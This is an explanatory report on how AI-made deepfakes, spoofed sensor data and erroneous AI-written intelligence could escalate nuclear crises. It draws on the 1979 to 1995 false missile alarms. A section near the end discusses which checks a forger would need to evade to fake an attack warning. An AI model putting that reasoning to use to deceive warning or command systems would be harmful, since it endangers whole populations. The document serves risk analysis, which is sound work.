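# How limited AI-caused deceptions and errors could escalate nuclear and military crises

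## What a nuclear crisis is and how a small harm can enter it

A nuclear crisis is a confrontation between states, at least one of them with nuclear weapons, in which leaders come to see the use of those weapons as a real possibility. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) lists short decision times and high stress among the key features of such a crisis. Crises usually grow out of real events, such as a border clash or a blockade, but false information can also start one or make it worse. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made some falsehoods, such as convincing fake voice recordings, easy to produce. It has also created new ways to make honest mistakes, since military staffs now use AI to sort intelligence and help write reports. The damage a falsehood does depends heavily on when it arrives.

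In a hypothetical case, two neighbouring nuclear powers have a long-running border dispute. An audio clip appears online in which a general of one country seems to tell his staff that the missile brigades will fire at dawn. The clip is a deepfake, meaning audio, video or an image made or altered with AI to pass as real. In a quiet month, people might believe it for perhaps a day. The general appears on television, the defence ministry issues a denial, and the other country's army stays where it is because it sees no unusual movement at the brigades' bases. Some investors lose money and a broadcaster apologises. But the same clip could appear in the third week of a border war, when the brigades really have left their bases, neither government believes the other's denials any more, and dawn is five hours away. Commanders on the other side may then decide that they cannot wait for the audio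 analysis, and move their own launchers into the field or strike the brigades first.

In the quiet month, the clip does a bounded harm, meaning that the incident itself limits the greatest damage it could plausibly cause. In the border war, the harm is potentially unbounded, because the clip can set off further events whose damage the first incident does not limit. Even an all-out nuclear war would do a finite amount of damage, but nothing about an audio clip determines how large that damage could be. The harm is only "potentially" unbounded because most forged clips would set off no further events, even in wartime. A bounded harm can still be large. A faulty autopilot can kill everyone on an aircraft, and the harm is bounded if the crash gives nobody a reason to bring down another.

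In an analysis hosted by Russia Matters, RAND researchers say the two settings are usually treated differently because leaders may be more willing to launch missiles on apparently credible signs of an attack during a war or a period of high tension. They present this as a general assumption among analysts, which is weaker evidence than a measurement.

### From sensor to launch order

The pressure to act before checking is greatest when nuclear missiles may be on their way, because they arrive so soon. States that fear such an attack maintain an early-warning system of satellites, radars and command centres that detect and report missile launches. This system is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems a state uses to warn, direct and give orders to its nuclear forces. The United States has released enough information about its procedures for an outsider to follow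 them from start to finish.

The sequence begins with sensors. Satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engine, and coastal radars can pick up missiles from submarines, as the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* explains in its account of the old Minuteman missile sites. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, went through a partly redacted 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced it, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds. It divides warning into three tasks:

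- Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as an aurora or the glare of the sun.
- Discrimination means working out whether the launch threatens anyone the system protects.
- Notification means passing the result to command centres.

Staff can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but according to the instruction, no adjustment eliminates false reports. The main protection against them is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical effects, here infrared satellites and radar. A burst of sunlight that causes a false report from an infrared satellite should not show up on radar.

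The reports go to command centres, above all NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America. Staff there compare the sources and judge what they are looking at. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software already does part of the detecting and tracking, while people interpret the results. Agahi expects AI could help weed out false tracks and faulty sensors. Judging whether a real launch is a threat is harder, because it depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack.

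Regional commands accept more false reports than NORAD does. Missiles fired within a region have short flight times, so commanders there have chosen what the instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts speed ahead of certainty. In peacetime an operator at a regional warning site must take two actions to release a report, which guards against releasing one by accident. In a crisis or a war, when an accidental report would matter most, the site's commander may cut this to one. The regional and national systems also share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes worries that a fault in the shared parts could spread between them.

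If a warning still looks serious, the officers confer, and the president joins an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other advisers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the president hears an assessment of the attack, and the head of Strategic Command explains the options for retaliation. The president then decides, and needs nobody's agreement. To give the order, the president proves his or her identity with codes from a card and sends the choice to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, whose crews carry it out. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command whom the primer quotes, said that the order could not be reversed after that.

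All of this has to happen while the incoming missiles are in flight. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, estimates that subtracting the time needed to fire American missiles leaves 18 to 28 minutes for everything else, and the president gets only part of that.

| Stage | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Flight of a long-range missile from Russia to the United States | 30 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
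| Flight of a missile from a submarine closer to US shores | 15 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| President's time to absorb the warning and decide | under 10 minutes | Congressional Research Service |
| The same, by another estimate | 12 minutes at most | NTI |
| Firing land-based missiles after the order | 2 minutes | both |
| Firing submarine missiles after the order | 12 to 15 minutes | both |

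These figures are American, and they are estimates by analysts. Between neighbouring states the flight times can be much shorter.

The timetable is tightest under launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after an attack is detected but before it lands. Its purpose is to use land-based missiles before an attacker can destroy them in their silos. The idea is nearly as old as the missiles. In 1959 the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner discussed sensors that would allow missiles to "be fired before they are destroyed", according to a history by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Officials also had doubts early on. A critique from the Carter administration, published by the National Security Archive (2019), granted that a president could decide to retaliate within minutes but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

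The argument has changed little since. Critics say that the time pressure could lead to a nuclear war by mistake, and that a president without the option of a prompt launch would have to wait for better information. Defenders answer that a president can already choose to wait, since submarines may survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early. They add that a president is unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That last point is persuasive for a warning that comes unexpectedly, but weaker for one that comes during a war, when the president half expects an attack.

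### How conflicts escalate

Most false signals in a crisis would make a conflict somewhat worse rather than lead straight to a missile launch. The danger comes from what happens next. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study for the US Air Force, adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one side considers significant. These thresholds are subjective, and one side may not know where the other's are.

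The study distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation. Escalation is deliberate when a state knowingly crosses a threshold, usually to gain an advantage or avoid defeat. It is accidental when nobody intended the act itself, as when a bomber crew hits the wrong target because of a navigation error. It is inadvertent when the act was intended but those responsible did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory.

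Barry Posen, an American political scientist, gave the classic account of inadvertent escalation in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and a book, *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). He imagined a conventional war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet bloc, in which NATO attacked Soviet air-defence radars to protect its aircraft and Soviet submarines in the Arctic to protect its shipping. Each attack would make ordinary military sense, but losing the radars would damage Soviet early warning, and some of the submarines carried nuclear missiles. Leaders in Moscow might conclude that they would soon be unable to answer a nuclear first strike, and use their weapons while they still had them. China's forces present a similar problem. Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation* cites a 2019 Pentagon report which acknowledged that attacks on the command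 centres of China's conventional missiles could also degrade its nuclear command, with similar pressure to use the weapons before losing them.

An attack launched in response to a false report does not fit neatly into any of the three mechanisms. The commander who strikes the general's brigades does so on purpose, but the threat that prompted the strike never existed. *Dangerous Thresholds* treats this as deliberate escalation that resembles the accidental kind. A state can deter deliberate escalation by threatening to punish it, but threats do little to restrain a leader who believes an enemy attack has already begun, and they may confirm that belief.

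Inadvertent wars, which break out without a decision by policymakers, are historically rare, as analysts at CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, point out. This is a good reason to worry less about two governments sliding into a war that nobody chose. It is less reassuring about a war that begins with a false report, because then a leader does choose to fight but is wrong about the facts.

The best-known picture of escalation is the ladder that the American strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965, which has 44 rungs running from diplomatic protest to all-out nuclear war. In Prospect's summary, the lowest three rungs are gestures and solemn declarations, and dramatic military confrontations come at the ninth. At the top is what Kahn called "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has, as The Harvard Crimson explained in 1965. Kahn did not think that a crisis had to climb the whole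 ladder. States tend to stop at certain thresholds, called firebreaks, and the clearest one lies between conventional and nuclear weapons. In passages that the Hudson Institute has collected, Kahn judged that no other line was so easy to define and understand once a war had started, though he expected two or three uses of nuclear weapons to weaken it badly. The ladder is a flawed model for the effects of false signals because climbing is deliberate, while states can also escalate by accident. RAND researchers prefer the image of a climber crossing a steep ravine, where a slip is enough to cause a fall to the worst outcome at the bottom.

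### From a false signal to a war

The path from a false signal to a war has four steps: a trigger (the first false signal or error) appears, checks fail to catch it in time, someone acts on it, and the opponent responds.

In the invented border war, the clip is the trigger. The audio analysis will take until noon, but the threat is for dawn, so the check fails even if the analysts do their work perfectly. A commander then orders the launchers out of their garrisons. The general's government, which knows that it threatened nobody, sees no reason for the move and may well conclude that the other side is preparing to attack. By then, exposing the forgery may not help much, because the launchers have moved and the general's side has gone on alert in response. Analysts at HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, argue that escalation sustains itself whatever started it, because not losing becomes a goal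 in itself once a crisis has begun. Most triggers come to nothing because something interrupts these four steps, such as a denial that people believe, a second sensor that shows an empty sky or a commander who waits an hour.

Three kinds of trigger can start it:

- **Forged statements** are recordings, videos or messages that put words in the mouth of a leader or an officer. Herb Lin, in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, starts from the enormous volume of text, and increasingly of images and video, that AI can now generate. Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, quotes Lin's warning that this could overload analysts and shorten the time for decisions, which would weaken the checks as well as supply the trigger.
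- **False sensor data** can come from an enemy, through spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real. They can also come from a fault or a trick of nature, as in 1983, when a Soviet warning system took sunlight on clouds for five American missiles.
- **False AI-written reports** need no enemy at all. An analyst relies on an AI system that gets something wrong, and the error travels onward as intelligence. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, helps it on its way. One such report, about a Chinese ship's cargo, set US forces planning an operation in spring 2026, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

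## False missile warnings from 1979 to 1995 and what stopped them

The best-documented false triggers of the nuclear age are false reports of missile attack. Four get most of the attention: the American alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the Soviet alarm of September 1983 and the Russian alarm of January 1995. AI had no part in any of them, but they are useful here because in each case a false signal entered a working warning system and people had minutes to find out that it was false. The American records are much fuller than the Soviet and Russian ones. Officials in Washington wrote down what had happened within days, while most of what outsiders know about 1983 comes from interviews and later reconstruction.

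### How often the American system raised an alarm

After the June 1980 alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), describes three levels of conference call that linked four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate site in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers.

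Duty officers first held a missile display conference to compare sensor reports. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference followed. It brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and triggered the first steps to protect the forces. The last level, the missile attack conference, brought in the president.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
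|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

There were 3,703 routine conferences in eighteen months, or almost seven a day. In most of them, a sensor had picked up a natural source of heat, or staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor and wanted to check its output. The 147 conferences on possible threats averaged about one every four days. Writers sometimes present the 3,703 figure as a count of false alarms, which makes the system look far more dangerous than it was, since duty officers sorted out such signals every day. Probability models of accidental war also use these counts, and their results depend heavily on which row of the table is used.

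Two of the four threat assessment conferences were the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980. The other two were triggered by real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes left.

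In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands during training. The launches were not unusual, but Odom (1980) wrote in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The sensors correctly detected the missile, and the only error was in where it was heading.

Faults inside the computers also produced false messages. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that this happened two or three times a year, but nobody had kept a record before June 1980. One such fault led to a threat assessment conference in June 1978. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) notes that the conference lasted seven minutes, until NORAD traced the report to a computer mistake at a single radar. That radar came late in the warning sequence, so a real attack was unlikely to show up there first.

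### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's command post inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America. The data came from a simulated attack that staff were using to test NORAD's computers, and it had somehow entered the live warning display. The system then automatically sent it to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon.

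According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the simulation was part of a software test, not a wrongly loaded training tape as newspapers reported, and nobody could explain how its output reached the live screens. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

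Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, points out that the false attack looked like the all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles that operators had trained to expect. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war took off without the president aboard.

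SAC and the Pentagon caught the error because they received some data directly from the satellites and radars as well as through NORAD. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained this to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles in flight, but the radars that should have been tracking them were working normally and had detected nothing. The satellites had detected nothing either. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within sixty seconds, and the conference ruled the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's verdict.

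Accounts differ on how far the alert went. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's account is probably more accurate. He had a reason to reassure the president, but he was reporting within two weeks of the event on matters Carter could easily check.

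Brown concluded that the system corrected its errors before they could spread, but Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent Carter a secret complaint within days.

### The faulty chip of June 1980

Seven months later, the same computer complex produced three more false alarms. This time the fault was in the equipment that carried NORAD's warnings to the other command posts. To show that the lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. A 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

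The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes the results almost minute by minute. On 28 May SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles and the alternate command centre's showed 9,000. Both cleared within about six seconds, and nobody took any action.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles and then, eighteen seconds later, 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed no missiles because its data came by another route. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, less than two minutes after the first signal. Twelve minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's display also began to show missiles, including 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed.

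By then everyone involved believed the data were false. Hart and Goldwater list three reasons: no sensor had detected anything, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference anyway, to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no attack. Standing procedure required the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for take-off as soon as such a conference began, and it took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat. The conference ended thirty-two minutes after the first false display, and SAC stood its crews down a minute later.

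NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and found it on 6 June when the false warnings recurred. SAC's screens showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Programmers had installed a software trap after the first alarm to catch a repeat, but it failed to stop the false messages. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, says the alarm led to another threat assessment conference. That seems to be a mistake, since the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written on the day of the alarm, places the response below that level.

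A well-known story about Brzezinski probably also belongs to June 1980. Odom is said to have woken him at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. He had not woken his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, attributed the alarm to a training tape, so the National Security Archive's 2012 account dates it to November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the alarm and the jump in the missile count much better.

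Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged the data correctly at every step. They also defended SAC's decision to start the engines. Bombers need several minutes to escape an attack, and getting crews into aircraft does not commit anyone to sending them anywhere. GAO, however, wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both judgements can be true, because starting hundreds of engines can alarm an opponent even if no American officer is thinking of war.

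Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that after enough false alarms somebody might ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion at the command posts after the officers had recognised the data as false, and asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that began with a burst of stray data.

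The repairs were mostly simple. NORAD changed its line-checking messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and installed a screen that showed its staff what they were sending to everyone else, which they could not see before. SAC's duty officers were told to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers. A separate $16 million test centre removed the cause of the 1979 alarm. Brown still warned Carter that an unrelated fault might one day produce another false alert, and in 1985 GAO reported that false events had not stopped.

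### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet Union had long relied on a ring of ground radars to detect incoming warheads. These radars could not detect warheads beyond the horizon, so they gave Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes of warning. To extend that to perhaps 30 minutes, the Soviet military deployed satellites called Oko ("eye") to detect American missiles as they left their silos. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, explain how the satellites worked and reconstruct what probably went wrong.

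Like their American counterparts, the Soviet satellites were designed to detect the infrared light of a missile's exhaust, and reflected sunlight could be mistaken for it. To deal with this, the designers placed nine satellites in highly elliptical orbits, where they took turns watching the American missile fields from far above northern Europe. From there, the sensors viewed the fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the Earth's visible disc. Light from the ground had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere to reach the satellites, and the air absorbed much of it. A missile that had climbed above most of the air would stand out against this dimmed background.

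Just after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up. When the alarm sounded, Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Forden and colleagues think there were clouds high above Malmstrom that day. Light from high clouds passes through much less air than light from the ground, so the atmosphere would not have dimmed it as the satellite's designers had intended. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in all directions, but close to the equinox the sun, the clouds and the satellite could line up so that the clouds acted like mirrors. As different clouds came into line, the computer reported five launches, one after another.

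Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old engineer, was in command of the satellite centre that night, in a bunker south of Moscow. His job was to judge whether satellite warnings were genuine, and he had no authority over any missiles. A siren was sounding, and the computer rated the launches as real. He could not yet check the warning against radar, which covered only about the last 15 minutes of a missile's half-hour flight.

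Petrov decided that the alarm was false and gave several reasons in later interviews. According to Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union, which five missiles could not do. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new, and said in another interview that the warning had passed the system's many verification checks suspiciously fast. The radars later supported his decision by detecting nothing when the missiles should have come into view. Thirty years afterwards, he said he had never been sure that the alarm was false.

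What Petrov did with this judgement is less clear. In the popular version he kept the warning to himself, and Forden and colleagues write that he took no action. But they add that the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov remembered people there calling him for more information. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Soviet and Russian nuclear forces who co-wrote that paper, has since given a more definite account on his website, Russian Nuclear Forces (2022). He writes that the computer sends the alarm up the chain of command by itself, especially when it has counted more than one launch, and that Petrov contacted the next command centre to insist that the alarm was false. If this is right, Petrov could not have suppressed the warning, and his contribution was a human opinion that contradicted it.

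Petrov's decision took some nerve, because the satellites' designers were proud that a computer made the assessment instead of a person. The investigation afterwards was unfriendly, and Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit that the system had entered service too early. His superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the log. According to a semi-official history, the chief designer also had a "stern conversation" with the minister of defence.

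In 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping another satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. It viewed the same missile fields from a very different angle, and clouds could not reflect sunlight towards both satellites at once. This protected against the error of 1983, but it was not dual phenomenology because both satellites detected infrared light.

### The autumn of 1983

The alarm came at a very bad time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, an airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard, including a member of the US Congress. Soviet air defence had treated it as a spy plane. That error shows how the same armed forces could behave when commanders had to identify an aircraft quickly and expected the worst, although it did not involve the warning systems described above.

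Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack for some time. In a 1981 speech, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov made it the agency's main objective "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy" (National Security Archive, 2018, from Ukrainian KGB files). Under Operation RYaN, agents abroad collected possible signs of a coming strike. By 1983 Andropov led the Soviet Union. American bombers had been flying straight towards Soviet airspace and turning away at the last moment. NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within about ten minutes.

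In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which commanders rehearsed the steps towards using nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials feared that it was a cover for a real attack, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went to higher readiness. According to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021), intercepted signals showed that the alert of one unit, the 4th Air Army, "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American air force intelligence officer, saw signs of the Soviet alert and decided not to raise the readiness of Western forces in response. He later asked what might have happened if he had.

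Historians still argue about how frightened the Soviet leaders were. In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Moscow did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. But a later secret review, declassified in 2015, found that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", as quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The National Security Archive's *The 1983 War Scare* (2013), a large collection of documents from both sides, supports the view that some of the alarm in Moscow was real and some was for show. Documents the archive added in 2018 also show fear among senior people "to varying degrees".

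The false alarm and the Able Archer exercise were six weeks apart, and neither caused the other. But if the clouds over Montana had triggered the satellite warning during the exercise, it would have reached officers who were already looking for signs of an attack, which could have greatly affected how they interpreted it.

### How close 1983 came to war

Many accounts give Petrov sole credit for preventing a nuclear war. The World's article states that only "a doubting overnight officer" stopped a Soviet launch. Despite its title, NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says only that his decision may have saved the world. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report by Patricia Lewis and colleagues for Chatham House, the London institute of international affairs, examines 13 cases of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002, including all the alarms described here. It concludes that individual judgement,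 often against protocol, prevented nuclear use on several occasions.

Podvig has no doubt that Petrov acted well, but rejects the idea that he averted a war. He argues first that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, although people tend to assume that it had the American option of launching on warning. A warning from the satellites and radars could lead the Soviet leadership to issue a "preliminary command", which would make the forces ready to retaliate. The missiles would not launch until nuclear explosions had occurred on Soviet soil. In the 1980s the Soviet Union was working towards a faster option, firing while an attack was in progress, but this too depended on real explosions.

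Podvig's second argument is that someone higher in the chain of command would certainly have recognised the alarm as false. At least three levels stood between Petrov's centre and a decision: the command centre of the early-warning army, the command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and the General Staff.

Bruce Blair, the nuclear-command specialist quoted earlier, thought the danger was much greater. He believed that the whole Soviet system was geared to expect an attack and retaliate very quickly, and that leaders with only a couple of minutes to respond to a reported attack would have decided to strike back. Oleg Kalugin, a former head of foreign counterintelligence at the KGB, thought the danger was instead that Soviet leaders might conclude that the Americans were about to attack and that their own country should attack first.

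Most of this disagreement is about whether Soviet leaders would have kept to their plan. Podvig's detailed account of the plan makes it very unlikely that one officer's report would have led to a launch within minutes, as the popular story claims. His certainty about the higher levels of command is harder to accept. In 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear and called the incident "all but disastrous", and in 2022 he still acknowledged that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. The General Staff had little other information in those first minutes. The radars could not yet have detected any missiles, and the officer responsible for judging the satellite data would have vouched for it.

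A false alarm could also have had serious consequences short of a nuclear launch. If Petrov had confirmed the attack and the General Staff had issued the preliminary command, then by Podvig's account no missile would have left its silo, and after half an hour without explosions everyone would have known the alarm was false. In the meantime, Soviet forces would have been moving to a higher state of readiness. American intelligence might have noticed, and Washington would probably not have believed any explanation. How much danger Petrov averted therefore depends largely on how the United States would have reacted, which cannot be determined from Soviet documents.

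### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII, a large four-stage research rocket, from the island of Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw an object climbing fast from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines patrolled. Its early flight resembled that of a Trident missile. As in March 1980, the sensors had detected a real launch, but its purpose was unclear.

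Petrov's reasoning about numbers would have helped little here, because a single rocket off Norway fit fairly well with what planners in Moscow had long feared. They worried that an attack might open with one submarine missile, which would explode high above Russia and blind its radars before the main strike.

The alarm went further up the chain of command than any of the others. President Boris Yeltsin received his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for conferring with his commanders and authorising a launch, and announced the next day that he had used it for the first time. Within minutes the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Norway had told the Russian authorities about the flight weeks in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

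Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called this the most dangerous moment of the missile age in his book *War Scare* (1999). Some Russian commentators at the time suspected that Yeltsin was exaggerating to draw attention away from his war in Chechnya. The evidence against Pry's view is stronger than the evidence for it. Relations with the West were fairly good, no second missile appeared, and there is no sign that Yeltsin or his commanders came close to ordering a launch. In support of Pry's view, the warning did reach the one person who could order a launch, which never happened in the American incidents. But if Russia still meant to wait for explosions, as Podvig says the Soviet Union did, then using the briefcase was the same kind of precaution as SAC running its engines, though at a far higher level.

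### What exposed the errors and what a forger could imitate

None of these false signals was intended to deceive. The chip wrote twos at random, the clouds reflected sunlight, and the 1979 test data, though designed to look real, was never meant to fool the other command posts. Someone trying to deceive a warning system would know about the checks that worked and try to get past them.

The size and pattern of an attack would be the easiest details for a forger to get right. In June 1980 officers saw missile counts that kept changing and differed between command posts, and Petrov saw too few missiles for a plausible attack. A forger can choose a plausible number and send it to every command post. The 1979 simulation showed a plausible number by accident, and its size gave nobody a reason to doubt it. Judging a warning by its size can also lead to the opposite mistake, because an officer who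 dismisses any small attack as an error would dismiss a real one.

Independent sensors are much harder to defeat. They exposed all the American computer errors, usually within a minute or two, because the false data entered the system downstream of the sensors, and the raw readings contradicted it. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes officers in 1979 going back to the raw satellite data and checking with the radar stations. To pass those checks, a forger would have to produce a false heat source for the satellites and a matching false track for the radars, at the right times and in the right places. Breaking into the computers and lines that carry the readings would be more practical, and protection against that depends on how separate the routes are. In 1979 and 1980, SAC and the Pentagon had direct feeds that bypassed NORAD's computers, so they did not have to rely on NORAD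 alone.

The 1983 and 1995 alarms show two limits of this check. The second sensor may come too late, as the Soviet radars did for Petrov. And when a real rocket is in the air, more sensors will only confirm that it exists. In 1995, a written notice of the launch would have settled the matter at once, but it was in another office.

Having time to check the warning helped in every case. SAC telephoned NORAD, the General Staff called Petrov, and the Russian radar crews had a few minutes to watch where the rocket went. Someone faking an attack cannot easily stop people from checking but can leave them less time to do it, for instance by imitating a missile fired from a submarine near the coast instead of one from a silo half an hour's flight away. Checking by telephone also depends on the person who answers being who they seem to be, which officers in 1980 had little reason to doubt.

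Forged attack warnings might do harm even if no one believed them. The Union of Concerned Scientists notes that an accidental launch would require several things to go wrong, and that in most past incidents only one or two did. Each failure still leaves fewer safeguards in place. Repeated false alarms, even if all were correctly dismissed, could lead operators to distrust their screens, the danger Brown described to Carter in 1980. An attacker could deliberately cause that distrust, even with poor forgeries.

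## Forged statements and videos of leaders

Forging a statement by a leader is much easier than making two kinds of sensor show a false missile attack. A forger needs some recordings of the leader and some software, and can send the result straight to people's phones without having to get into a guarded warning centre. Byman, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, noted that nearly any party to a conflict could now produce realistic audio, video and text of its opponent's political and military leaders. Herb Lin adds, in *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, that the new tools need far less expertise than older ones, so more people can use them.

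### How a forgery could affect a decision

A forgery could influence a decision about war in two main ways. It may deceive the officials who make or prepare the decision, or it may deceive the public, the press or the troops, whose reaction then puts pressure on leaders, even those who know the recording is fake.

A forgery meant to deceive officials needs to convince only one or two people, provided they are in a position to act on it. They must see it before anyone exposes it and act before they consult anybody. Such forgeries usually fail at this last step, because a minister can check with staff and ambassadors or make a phone call. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, describes a less direct route. American officials trying to verify a warning of attack may look for context in foreign leaders' recent statements, social media and foreign news before deciding what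 to report to their superiors. A forged video could therefore affect the assessment a president hears even if the president never sees the video.

For a forgery to escalate a crisis through public pressure, many people must believe it long enough to act on it, and their government must care how they react. Adan Mirza, a doctoral researcher in Islamabad, describes such a sequence in *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (Modern Diplomacy, 2025), in which civilians panic at a forged statement by a military figure, the news media spread the fear, and politicians respond to it. Such forgeries tend to fail because the real leader can usually appear on camera within hours.

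Leaders can also use forgeries that they know to be false, in which case exposing the forgery does little good. In October 2022, Russia alleged that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that spreads radioactive material. According to Drollette's summary, the researcher Polina Sinovets thinks Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to support the allegation and to justify in advance a possible Russian use of a tactical nuclear weapon. In this account, he aimed to intimidate Ukraine and its allies while Russian troops withdrew from part of the Kherson region.

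### The Pakistani defence minister's tweet of 2016

The clearest case of a falsehood deceiving a senior official did not involve AI. On 20 December 2016, a website called AWD News published a false story that Israel's defence minister had threatened to destroy Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it sent ground troops to Syria. Three days later, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, replied on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too."

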